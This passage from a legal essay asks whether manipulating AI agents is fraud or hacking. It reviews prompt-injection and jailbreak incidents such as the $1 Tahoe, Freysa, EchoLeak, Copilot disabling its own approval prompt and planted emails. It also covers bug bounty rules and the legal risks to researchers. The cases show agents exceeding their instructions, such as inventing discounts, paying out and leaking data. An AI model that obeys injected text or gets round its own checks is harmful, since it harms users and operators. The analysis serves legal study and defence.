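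The approach works less well when the agent departs from its instructions. The shopkeeper told the agent not to pay more than $200, so he never decided to pay $900 to anyone who claimed to be the manager. If a human clerk had fallen for the same claim, the clerk's belief would have been enough to make the shop a victim of deceit. With an AI agent, the shop can point only to its decision to let a persuadable machine handle money, which is not a decision to trust this particular claim. *Quoine* offers little help, because a language model doesn't simply do what its operator set it to do. The trial judge in that case expressly left open how the law should treat a program that might be said to have a mind of its own.

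Reliance is therefore easiest to attribute to the shop when its agent obeyed instructions and hardest when the agent broke them. The opposite is true of the argument for hacking, which is weakest for the false story.

### When nobody checks the refunds

How much of the theory survives depends on the way the shop supervises its agent.

| How the shop handles refunds | Does a lie to the agent deceive a person? |
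|---|---|
| A manager approves each one after reading the agent's summary | Yes, if the summary repeats the lie |
| A manager checks a sample at the end of the week | Yes, but only after the money has gone |
| Nobody looks at individual refunds | Only through the shopkeeper's earlier decision to trust customers |

The theory that the person behind the agent is the one deceived is strongest when a manager approves every refund. The agent reports that the parcel is lost, the manager believes it, and she releases the money. Even the nonsense string could deceive her if it made the agent write that a $900 refund was due. The customer who poses as the manager would probably fail, because the agent's report would go to the real manager. The hard bargainer would deceive nobody if the agent accurately reported what he had said.

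If the manager only checks a sample afterwards, the lie may stop her from noticing the loss, but it did not persuade her to pay. So it would be hard to say that the customer got the money by deceiving her.

The hidden email case raises the same difficulty. The outsider hides his text from the worker, who relies on the assistant to handle her mail. But if the assistant forwards the file without asking her, she hasn't decided anything. A pickpocket also hides what he is doing from his victim, but his crime is theft, not fraud. If the assistant instead asked the worker to confirm each message and, because of the hidden text, told her that the file was going to her accountant, she would release it because of a false belief that the outsider had caused.

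The fake invoice that Sublime Security found could work the same way. If the controller's agent told him the invoice was genuine and he paid it, he would be the victim of a fairly ordinary fraud. So whether an outsider has deceived a person may depend on a confirmation setting in someone else's software, which the outsider probably knows nothing about.

A court could reduce this element of luck by looking at what the manipulator intended, as the judges in Brazil and Connecticut did. Customers often can't tell whether a person is behind a chat window, or whether one will look at the refund later. A customer who lies about his parcel without caring who reads the lie is willing to deceive a person if there is one. Since wire fraud covers schemes that fail, a prosecutor could argue that this willingness is enough even if only software processed his message. The same argument applies to the false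 manager.

It does not apply to the customer with the nonsense string. Nobody would send meaningless characters to a human clerk and expect $900 in return. This customer knows he is dealing with a machine, and his plan depends on no person reading what he typed.

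## When is manipulation neither hacking nor fraud?

The hard bargainer, who gets his $900 without lying, has probably committed neither fraud nor hacking if the $200 limit is only in the system prompt. It may be right to say that a shop that loses money this way has a problem with its own agent, and perhaps a civil claim, but is not the victim of a crime.

### The argument from invitation

A shop that gives a persuadable agent control of its money and opens the chat to the public has invited people to persuade the agent. Customers may ask for more than a shop owes them. When a human clerk gives in too easily, the employer has made a bad bargain, and the customer isn't prosecuted. The shop presumably chose an agent over a web form because an agent can discuss requests, so it has little reason to complain when customers use the agent that way. It can also prevent the loss more cheaply than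 anyone else, by setting a limit in the payment software. If prosecutors pursued every customer who persuaded an agent to go beyond its instructions, shops would have less reason to set that limit.

Some online shops openly invite customers to haggle with a chatbot. Fortune (2024) describes one such chatbot, Nibble. A customer named McGowan told it to ignore its instructions and sell him a mattress for £500, but it refused and made a counteroffer. Other people then tried to trick it, and the company's cofounder says they all failed. Calling McGowan a failed hacker would be strange, because the chatbot was built to haggle with customers.

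But a shop that invites customers to haggle isn't allowing them to lie. It expects them to exaggerate their disappointment, not to invent lost parcels, pose as the manager or enter nonsense strings. The argument also doesn't apply to the outsider who sends the hidden email, because the office worker never offered her assistant to the public.

### The one-dollar car

In 2023 a software engineer noticed that the chatbot on a Chevrolet dealer's website ran on ChatGPT, and he got it to write a computer program. After his screenshots spread, other people began trying to make the chatbot act against the dealer's interests, as Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) recounts. The Decoder reports that one of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with customers and to describe its offers as binding, and that it then accepted his offer of $1 for a 2024 Chevy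 Tahoe.

Business Insider said the sale was not legally binding but did not explain why. Courts generally ask what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood, and someone who has just dictated the chatbot's reply can't reasonably think the dealer means to sell him a new car for a dollar. The dealer could ignore the "agreement". The company that supplied the chatbot shut it down on the dealer's site. Its chief executive said that people had spent hours trying to manipulate the chatbot, that most of their attempts had failed, and that it had never disclosed confidential data.

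Colin Fraser pretended to be a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The chatbot cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300. The discount was much smaller than Bakke's, but Fraser's approach was legally riskier. If he had tried to buy the car at that price, the dealer might have honored it without noticing anything wrong, and a prosecutor could have argued that his claim to be a manager was a material lie.

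### A game of persuasion

Unlike the dealer's chatbot, which could only talk, Freysa controlled real money. It was an agent released as a game in November 2024, with instructions never to hand over its cryptocurrency, and players paid to send it messages trying to persuade it to hand the money over. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), the first message cost $10, the price rose 0.78% with each message, and 70% of the fees went into the prize. After 482 attempts by 195 players, one player won $47,316. Willison points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could inspect the system prompt and source code, so the players could see the rule they were trying to make the agent break.

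The winner misled the agent about what its payment function did, and it released the prize. If he had done this to a shop's agent, a prosecutor could have pointed to a false statement, made to get money, that clearly affected the outcome. But the organizers had asked people to trick the agent, and the other players had paid their fees on that understanding, much as poker players accept that their opponents will bluff. He also did not enter anything closed to him, because the organizers had sold him the chance to make the agent pay.

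Few shops would agree to such a game. But Freysa shows that whether it's wrong to manipulate an agent depends on what the owner of the money has agreed to.

### Bargains with a shop's chatbot

Most operators invite less manipulation than Freysa's organizers did, but more than they intend. One shop owner used a chatbot to answer questions overnight. According to the owner's account in dev.ua, a customer talked to it for an hour, got it to show off its arithmetic, moved on to percentage discounts and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25% off and later raised the discount to 80%. When the code didn't work, the customer paid a deposit on a large order, wrote the code in the comments and later threatened to sue. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

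*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a post on a Syracuse University law journal's website, treats this as a question of apparent authority. Apparent authority would not help this customer much, because someone who spends an hour steering a chatbot toward an 80% discount has good reason to doubt that the shop would agree to it.

An honest customer is in a better position even if he bargains. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reports that Robert Brown turned down a warranty company's first offer, asked in the chat for the maximum payout of $3,000, and received a reply accepting. By his account, his contract let the company pay him cash instead of repairing or replacing the unit, so he had little reason to be suspicious of the reply. Some firms honor their chatbots' mistakes anyway, as a BMW dealer did with an offer of $27,162.79, according to The Autopian.

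### When one side's machine gets it wrong

Contract law limits people's ability to profit from the other side's mistakes. For example, if a seller quotes a price per pound but means per piece, a buyer who realizes this can't hold the seller to the quoted price. This rule is harder to apply when machines make the deal, because it is harder to establish what each side realized.

The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but failed to update the program that placed most of the exchange's standing orders, which left few orders on the exchange. The exchange's software then wrongly calculated that two customers trading with borrowed funds might be unable to repay, so it bought ether for them at the best price available. The seller was a trading firm, B2C2, whose program had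 too few orders to work from and so quoted its fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, compared with a market rate of about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The majority held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Under the ordinary rule, a mistake voids a contract only if it concerns a term and the other side actually knows about it. Singapore also has a more flexible rule that applies when the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. The majority thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term. It also found that B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had no guilty knowledge at any time from writing his program until the trades took place. He had chosen the fallback price mainly to protect the firm if something unexpected happened,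 not to exploit other people's errors.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, believed the court should ask what Boonen would have thought if he had known the circumstances of the trades. Boonen had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown", which made the answer fairly clear. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and saw no reason to bind people to a result that anyone would recognize as a malfunction.

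The hard bargainer's knowledge is easier to establish, because he took part in the conversation. But the majority's distinction between mistakes about terms and mistakes about circumstances could help him. The agent offered $900 and he accepted, so the figure was not a typing error. The shop's mistake was to assume that its agent would follow the system prompt, which is much like assuming that an exchange will work properly. Mance's approach suits language models better, because it doesn't depend on what a programmer foresaw.

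UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, addressed the problem in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can adopt. Under Article 7, an automated system's action is normally attributed to whoever uses the system, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. According to the accompanying guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), Article 8 is aimed mainly at AI systems with unpredictable output. Countries may leave Article 8 out, because the drafters thought existing law was probably adequate.

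Article 8 would easily settle the case of the one-dollar car. It would also let Nibble's customers rely on the prices they negotiate, since the shop expects its chatbot to haggle. In the $900 case, if the agent has told the customer about the limit, he knows that the shop doesn't expect such a payment. The shop might have more trouble with the other condition, because anyone who deploys an agent in 2026 can reasonably expect that some customer will persuade it to exceed a limit that exists only in its prompt. According to the guide, the drafters had in mind outcomes that the user would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, had it known about them. That favors the shop, but a court might still have little sympathy for a firm that ignored a well-known weakness.

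The parties can also agree on a different rule. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for businesses, circulated in May 2026.

If the shop has already paid, it can sue to recover money paid by mistake, and it generally doesn't have to show that the customer did anything wrong. The hard bargainer may therefore have to return the $900 even if he has committed no crime. But the shop's claim fails if a valid contract entitles him to the money, which is why Quoine's claim of unjust enrichment failed.

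### Holding a firm to what its chatbot says

A shop that relies on these rules must also accept responsibility when its agent misleads an honest customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that travelers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund on that basis.

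The tribunal called the airline's denial of responsibility for the chatbot "a remarkable submission." It held that a chatbot is part of a company's website, like any other page, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss.

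A manipulator would have trouble using this decision. Bakke could not say that he had reasonably relied on words he had dictated. The tribunal also aimed to compensate Moffatt for the loss the false information caused, and did not enforce the chatbot's statement as a promise. If an agent promised the hard bargainer $900 and the shop stopped the payment, he would have lost only his time, so a claim like Moffatt's would get him little or nothing.

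### Improper means

Trickery can also lead to civil liability even if it breaks no other law. Under the federal trade-secret statute, a company can sue someone who acquires its secret by "improper means", a term that includes theft, bribery and misrepresentation. The information must be valuable because it is secret, and the company must have taken reasonable steps to protect it.

The classic example is the Fifth Circuit's *E. I. du Pont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970). A client unknown to duPont hired the photographers Rolfe and Gary Christopher to photograph a chemical plant it was building in Texas. They took sixteen photographs from an airplane, without trespassing or breaking any aviation rule. The court held that this could still be an improper way to obtain a trade secret. It condemned "deviousness under circumstances in which countervailing defenses are not reasonably available",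 and did not think duPont should have to put a roof over a building site. According to a contemporary case note, *Aerial Photography Is an Improper Means of Acquiring a Trade Secret*, the proper ways to learn a secret were independent research, reverse engineering and voluntary disclosure by its owner.

In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit applied similar reasoning to a public website. Compulife sold life-insurance quotes drawn from a secret database of rates. Anyone could look up a quote on its site, but a competitor used a bot to collect millions of them. The court told the trial court to reconsider whether the competitor had stolen a trade secret. It reasoned that using the bot could be improper even though each quote was public, because no person could have collected so many by hand. The law firm Proskauer reports that the Eleventh Circuit upheld a finding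 of liability in 2024. McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, objected that the first decision widened liability for collecting web data just as other appeals courts were narrowing it under the CFAA.

A person who gets a chatbot to reveal its system prompt will probably argue that he reverse engineered it. Reverse engineering means working out how a lawfully obtained product was made, and the statute expressly allows it. Bush and Gray accept that no court has decided the point but think the defense should fail, because prompt injection extracts the secret directly. They cite *Alcatel v. DGI* (1999), in which a competitor obtained software by deception and then studied it. The Fifth Circuit held that the deception made the means improper.

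Their argument is convincing when someone poses as the chatbot's developer, since the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. It is less convincing when a competitor infers the instructions from answers to ordinary questions. That looks much more like reverse engineering, at least if he doesn't do it on the scale seen in *Compulife*. If the chatbot reveals its prompt to anyone who asks, its owner has arguably disclosed it voluntarily. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim after Doximity made a similar point.

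An operator can also protect itself in a way duPont could not, by leaving valuable secrets out of the prompt. The Eleventh Circuit held that weak protection does not by itself make a method of acquiring a secret proper, but a court that follows *duPont* closely might ask why the secret was in the prompt at all. The worker in the hidden email case has a better answer, since her assistant can't handle her mail without access to it. If the confidential file is a trade secret, her employer may be able to sue the outsider even if his hidden text was only a command and asserted nothing false.

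The standard is too vague for a general criminal offense. In *duPont*, the court declined to list improper practices and said that whether a practice was improper would depend on time, place and circumstances. Businesses that compete for secrets can tolerate that uncertainty more easily than a shopper who risks prison for pressing a refund agent too hard.

### When the defender is the manipulator

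Defenders manipulate AI agents too. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) describes a method developed by Tracebit, a security company that plants decoys in its customers' computer systems. An intruder's AI agent searches a system for passwords and opens a decoy that looks like one. The decoy contains a short text on a subject that the model's developer, or the company serving the model, has set it to refuse. The agent often stops working, and the defender gets an alert.

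Tracebit tested this on five models in a mock corporate cloud account, scoring 152 attacks, some with the planted text and some without it. *Context Bombs* (Tracebit, 2026) reports that the text cut the share of attacks that gained full administrator access from 57% to 5%, and from 93% to zero for the strongest agent. Tracebit sells these decoys, so it has an interest in the result, but the effect is large. In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) notes that the planted text works only on agents with guardrails, and he expects more attackers to run models without them.

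Tracebit's customer is the manipulator under the definition used for the five test cases, because he plants text that makes an agent do something its operator never approved. The outsider does the same with his hidden email. Criminals used the technique first. Cox mentions malware that carried text aimed at any AI tool inspecting it, and text written to make such tools refuse to continue.

The defender would therefore violate a law against all text that makes an agent depart from its instructions. Even existing law, read literally, could cover him, because the CFAA's damage offense includes making a program unavailable, and stopping the intruder's agent arguably does that. A court would probably resist this reading because the agent fetched the text from a place it had no right to enter, and the intruder can restart the agent.

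Fraud law is less of a problem for the defender. His decoy is a deliberate deception, but he isn't trying to get anyone's money or property, and few people would call him dishonest. Any theory that depends on what the manipulator takes, or on whether he enters someone else's system, will also distinguish the defender from the outsider, who wants the worker's file.

That doesn't excuse everything a defender might plant. Tracebit acknowledges that its text could stop harmless agents, including the defender's own, and suggests choosing wording that affects only other companies' models. A shop could put similar text on its public pages to disable its customers' price-comparison agents, which have done nothing wrong. A commenter on Schneier's post proposes planting text that makes an attacker's model reveal its own secrets. That goes beyond stopping an intruder, because the defender would be taking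 information from someone else's computer. The CFAA has no general exception for victims who hack back.

### Where civil remedies run out

Leaving manipulation to the civil courts works best when the operator knows who the customer is and can cancel the deal. The Chevrolet dealer only had to ignore a chat message, and the shopkeeper with the 80% code refunded a deposit before sending any goods. An agent that pays immediately may send the money to someone the shop can't find. The Block could identify Freysa's winner only by a pseudonym. A shop can ask a court to order a website or payment company to name a customer, but that would usually cost more than $900, and the records may show that the customer is in another country. Police have more power to trace people, but they can generally use it only if they suspect a crime.

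Civil remedies are also a weak deterrent. If the customer with the nonsense string risks nothing worse than having to return the money, he may as well try the next shop. He could take $900 from each of a hundred shops, none of which would find it worthwhile to sue.

Contracts don't help against strangers. A shop can forbid tampering in its terms of use, but Henderson and Lemley point out that such terms bind at most the people who deal with the company. The outsider who sends the hidden email has agreed to no terms, made no bargain that a court could undo, and received no mistaken payment that he could return. Trade-secret law may protect the worker's employer if the file contains a formula or a customer list. But if it contains a client's medical history, the client has lost her privacy and has neither a contract with the outsider nor a trade secret to defend.

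## How security teams and researchers classify it

Few courts have ruled on the manipulation of AI agents, but the companies that make the agents routinely have to classify it. When a researcher reports getting an assistant to leak a file, someone at the company must decide whether the researcher has found a security flaw, a weakness in the model, or a trick no different from a phone scam.

### From private report to public record

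The usual procedure for reporting security flaws is older than language models. The researcher reports the flaw privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing anything. The company then announces the flaw under a number from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue that gives everyone the same name for each flaw. The company normally adds a severity score out of 10 and may pay the researcher a reward, called a bounty.

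EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, followed this course. According to Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), the security firm Aim Labs reported it in January 2025. An attacker could plant instructions in material Copilot processed, and Copilot would then send out private data in a web link. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows that Microsoft reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 on April 9 and published it on June 11. By then Microsoft had fixed the flaw, and customers did not need to do anything. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious exploitation.

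Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, which counts as critical. The score is calculated from the answers to a fixed set of questions. Microsoft answered that an attacker could work over a network without much difficulty, needed no account and did not need the victim to do anything. It rated the harm as high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability. If the victim had needed to click on something, the score would have been 8.2.

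The score doesn't depend on whether the attacker's text was a command, a lie or gibberish, so it can't help a court choose between hacking and fraud. It is more useful for applying the CFAA's damage offense, which requires an impairment to integrity or availability. Microsoft thought most of the harm was of another kind.

The technical category is no more decisive. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak as command injection. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces the February 2026 version of Microsoft's entry, which uses a wider category, "injection", that also includes SQL injection. The category's full name refers to a failure to neutralize "special elements", meaning characters that a program treats as part of a command, and ordinary English has no such characters. Microsoft had to choose from a list that engineers wrote for conventional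 software, so its choice is weak evidence that EchoLeak and SQL injection are alike in law.

A second case, CVE-2025-53773, comes closer to conventional hacking. It affected GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that normally asks users for approval before it runs a command on their computer. Researcher Johann Rehberger found that planted text could make the assistant change its own settings so that it stopped asking. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 and rated its severity 7.8 out of 10. The approval step was a real barrier in software, but the agent had the power to remove it, much like a refund agent that can use a manager's override.

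### Reports that companies turned down

Google, however, declined to treat another report of hidden text as a security bug. In 2025 Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail tested AI assistants with characters that people can't see but models process as text. DeepSeek, Grok and Google's Gemini were vulnerable, while ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted. Google replied that the attack "can only result in social engineering", as quoted in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, and that a fix would not make users less prone to such attacks. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* describes how an attacker could hide such text in an email that Gemini summarizes for its user.

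Google's answer makes some sense if the worst result is a misleading summary. The user would have to believe the summary and act on it, so the attacker would be deceiving a person through a machine. But it is a weaker reason not to fix the problem, because three competing assistants had resisted the same trick. Gemini also has access to its users' mail and documents, so hidden text might affect more than a summary.

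Microsoft has turned down reports too. The engineer John Russell published four issues that he considered vulnerabilities in Copilot, including one that got it to reveal its system prompt. Microsoft replied that they did not meet its criteria, according to the security company TecnetOne. Researchers at Tenable found they could inject a prompt into GitHub's coding assistant through the name of a file. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the vendor decided in 2025 that there was no security issue, because an existing feature called Workspace Trust, which asks programmers whether they trust a folder's contents, should deal with the risk.

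Yet Microsoft has accepted reports that look similar. Researchers writing for the Cloud Security Alliance built an agent with Microsoft's tools and got it to leak data without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it within two months. The researchers' tests suggested the fix was mainly a filter that recognized their prompts. In 2026 the security firm Varonis questioned Copilot about itself until its answers revealed how someone could steal data through it. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number and patched it, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

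Companies seem more willing to call something a vulnerability when the agent itself sends out someone else's data than when the manipulator learns about the agent or a person still has to make a mistake. The method of manipulation doesn't explain the difference, since hidden or misleading text appears both in cases they called vulnerabilities and in cases they didn't.

### What the bounty rules pay for

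Published bounty rules make much the same distinction. Google started a separate program for AI flaws in October 2025, after paying more than $430,000 for such reports. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that the program excluded prompt injections and jailbreaks. But heise online's *Google* reported that it covers injections the victim can't see, if they change the victim's account. Its example is an attacker who uses a calendar entry to open someone's smart shutters and switch on the lights.

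These accounts are compatible if Google pays for what an injection does to a victim rather than for the injection itself. The most serious category covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact", as quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The top reward is $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses. In *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask people to report unsafe content through the product's feedback button instead, because it records the context and model version that Google's safety teams need for retraining. Google's earlier rules (2023) also excluded harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already made possible.

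Microsoft classifies prompt injection as inference manipulation, which means changing a model's response without changing the model. Its severity guide rates each case by security impact and assesses content problems separately. Microsoft pays up to $8,000 for such cases in Copilot, the same as for improper input validation, a common flaw in ordinary software (Microsoft's reward table). Under its rules in December 2024, reports of injections that affect only the attacker typically earned nothing. By contrast, Microsoft (2025) counts indirect injection among the security vulnerabilities people report to it, and describes the theft of users' data as one of the technique's most widely demonstrated effects.

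In March 2026, OpenAI announced a public bounty program for safety problems that may not qualify as security vulnerabilities, alongside its existing program for security flaws. The new program covers third-party prompt injection (OpenAI, 2026). To qualify, an outsider's text must hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and the attack must work at least half the time. If a user gets access to features or data beyond their authorized permissions, OpenAI sends the report to the security program. The public safety program excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private competitions for dangerous ones, such as those involving biological weapons.

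| Company | Injection that harms someone else | Jailbreak in one's own session |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Pays if it changes the victim's account or leaks data | Takes reports as product feedback, without a bounty |
| Microsoft | Pays according to the security impact | Assesses content problems separately |
| OpenAI | Pays if it works at least half the time and does harm | Pays only in occasional private programs |

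Anthropic has been more willing to pay for jailbreaks. In 2025, while testing a new defense against questions about weapons, it offered selected researchers up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards across many forbidden topics. Such a jailbreak may not harm anyone's account, so Anthropic was paying for the breach of its content safeguards itself. This comes closer to Kilovaty's view that such safeguards are barriers, though a company can pay people to test a safeguard without considering everyone who gets past it a hacker.

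Of the five test cases, the rules cover the hidden email best. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would probably all pay a researcher who showed that this attack could work in their products. The refund cases fit less well because the user is the manipulator and the shop is the victim. Still, Microsoft could not dismiss a $900 payment as affecting only the attacker, and OpenAI accepts reports of other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is material. All three companies would have little interest in the false story because the agent followed its instructions.

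### OpenAI's comparison with scams

OpenAI pays people to find prompt injections, which it describes as a kind of social engineering. It expanded on the comparison in December 2025, when it reported on tests of the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI had trained another model to attack the agent. The attacking model could try a hidden instruction in a simulator, study what the agent did, and revise the instruction before its final attempt. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

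OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate. It distinguishes injection, which targets the agent, from phishing, which targets a person, and from attacks that exploit a flaw in the browser. This leaves open whether the agent is more like a gullible employee or a faulty program.

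The Decoder called the comparison misleading. One good reason to agree is that OpenAI could respond to the new attacks by training an improved model and giving it to every Atlas user, whereas no employer can correct all its employees overnight. The comparison also suits OpenAI commercially, because customers may forgive a risk that looks like crime in general more readily than a product defect.

But some injections work by lying. OpenAI published an email from 2025 that outside researchers had used against ChatGPT. It looked like a routine follow-up about a company reorganization and falsely stated that the assistant had full authorization to retrieve employees' details and submit them to a compliance system. In testing, it worked half the time. A fraud prosecutor could easily identify the false statement. OpenAI analyzes such attacks as combining a way to influence the agent with a capability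 that is dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a stranger. It therefore tries to detect when the agent is about to send out private information and asks the user to confirm, whether or not the attacker's text was true.

### Testers and the hacking label

Researchers find these weaknesses by doing what a manipulator does, so a broad law against manipulation could apply to them too. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues examined this risk under the CFAA in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), before AI agents were common. They considered eight kinds of attack on a machine learning service, such as one that identifies what is in a photograph. They assumed that the researcher was a legitimate user who could send queries and see the answers, and that the terms of service forbade reverse engineering and interference.

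At the time, appeals courts disagreed about whether someone could exceed authorized access merely by using a computer for a forbidden purpose. If so, only one of the eight attacks clearly fell outside the access offense. If the offense required getting past a technical barrier, six fell outside it, and the exceptions were tampering with a model while its users downloaded it and exploiting bugs in the software underneath it. Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading, and it largely did so the following year in *Van Buren*.

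Their conclusions about the damage offense are harder to apply. They thought researchers caused no damage by adding harmless code to ransomware so that an antivirus program would classify it as safe. But they thought researchers probably did cause damage by sending an image classifier special queries that made it count squares, a task its creators had not intended. In both cases, carefully designed input makes the model give unwanted answers but leaves the model unchanged. The nonsense string could be compared to either case, so a researcher who tried it on a shop's agent would not know which conclusion applied.

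They also argued that a narrow CFAA would lead to better security. Companies that can't rely on their terms of service have more reason to build technical defenses. Those terms are unlikely to deter criminals, but researchers read them and may drop a project as a result.

The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy reduced the risk further by directing federal prosecutors to decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, describe the policy as a useful signal but note doubts about whether it changed what prosecutors do. The policy does not stop a company from suing.

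The policy also defines good-faith research in terms of testing or correcting a security flaw or vulnerability. That could cause problems for people who study jailbreaks or how models give in to pressure, because companies often say these are not security flaws. A researcher whose report Google sends to product feedback might have to persuade a prosecutor that the work was security research.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues called on AI companies to offer researchers a safe harbor, a promise not to punish them for work done under agreed rules. They wanted protection from both lawsuits and account suspensions, since a suspension alone can end a project. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorized.

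Such a promise covers only the company's own systems. OpenAI's permission to test its models does not extend to a shop's refund agent built on one of them. OpenAI also requires that any account used as a victim be the researcher's own test account, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. A researcher who planted text in a stranger's inbox to make a demonstration more realistic would lose the protection.

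### Why fraud may be worse for testers

Xiao and colleagues found that calling manipulation fraud rather than hacking can leave researchers with less protection, even though they don't intend to cheat anyone. The team had planned to have participants wear simple disguises and show various identity cards to test commercial systems that check internet users' ages. They took care to avoid unauthorized access to any computer, but their lawyers worried most about fraud, because the study depended on giving the systems false information.

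Tests of AI agents often depend on deception. To test whether a refund agent will obey a false manager, a researcher has to pose as the manager. The CFAA may not apply because the chat is open to everyone, but the researcher has made a false statement, which is obviously material if the agent pays. The Justice Department's 2022 policy on good-faith security research concerns charges under the CFAA, and the department has no equivalent for wire fraud. Xiao and colleagues point out that many researchers now assume their remaining risks are mostly civil. Tests that rely on deception still carry a risk of prosecution for fraud.

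Prosecutors charged the programmer Aaron Swartz with both wire fraud and CFAA offenses for downloading academic articles in bulk from the JSTOR database. They argued that he used deception by changing his computer's network addresses to look like a different visitor. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether this was fraud.

A researcher can answer that wire fraud requires an intent to defraud. This is a better defense than he has under the CFAA, where good motives don't count. A tester who records that the agent paid, reports it and returns the money can argue that he never had a scheme to get money. The Supreme Court's decision in *Kousisis*, two months after Xiao and colleagues presented their paper, weakens that argument because returning the money is not a complete defense. He would need to stress that his aim was to learn how the agent behaves and that the payment was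 incidental.

Even a researcher who takes no money may obtain property in the form of confidential information, which could include a system prompt. Xiao and colleagues find some help for researchers in *Desnick v. ABC* (1995), in which a federal appeals court rejected a fraud claim over an undercover television report on an eye clinic. The court reasoned that the only scheme had been to expose bad practices. Researchers who uncover a dangerous flaw could cite the ruling, but it was a civil case, and someone who tests a well-protected agent has no bad practice to expose.

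The First Amendment offers researchers uncertain protection. In 2018 a federal court recognized that they have a free-speech interest in harmlessly misrepresenting themselves to websites. The Supreme Court has struck down a law against false claims to military honors, but it said that lies told to commit fraud remain unprotected. A researcher would therefore have to show that his lie was not part of a fraud.

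Legal risk may stop research even when the researchers would have a good defense at trial. Xiao and colleagues note that a university may stop a project to avoid becoming the test case, and that a graduate student on a visa risks far more than a tenured professor. They also worry about officials who dislike a study's subject. In 2021 Missouri's governor threatened criminal action against a person who had revealed that a state website exposed private data.

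They advise getting permission where possible, deceiving no more than the study requires and avoiding receiving anything of value. To study a refund agent, researchers could run a copy of the shop's software with imaginary money. The shop would have to cooperate, and the results might not match those from the live system, where the agent has real customers and the payment software has real limits.

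A researcher who tests an agent with nonsense strings tells it nothing false, so he faces less risk under the fraud statute. But his input looks more like an exploit than other forms of manipulation do, so a prosecutor might prefer a hacking charge. Testers would need protection under both laws even if manipulation were given a single label.

### What courts can take from industry practice

Courts should give these practices the most weight as evidence of what a company has permitted. A bounty program that invites people to attack an agent is a form of consent, much like Freysa's game, so someone who follows the program's rules has a strong defense against a claim of unauthorized access or fraud.

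Public rules can also be evidence of what a defendant knew. If a company tells its users to report jailbreaks through a feedback button, a prosecutor will find it harder to prove that an ordinary user who tried one knew he was breaking into a computer. This inference is limited, because a company can decline to pay for reports of something without allowing it. Google would not pay a researcher for proving that people fall for fake invoices, but sending fake invoices is still a crime.

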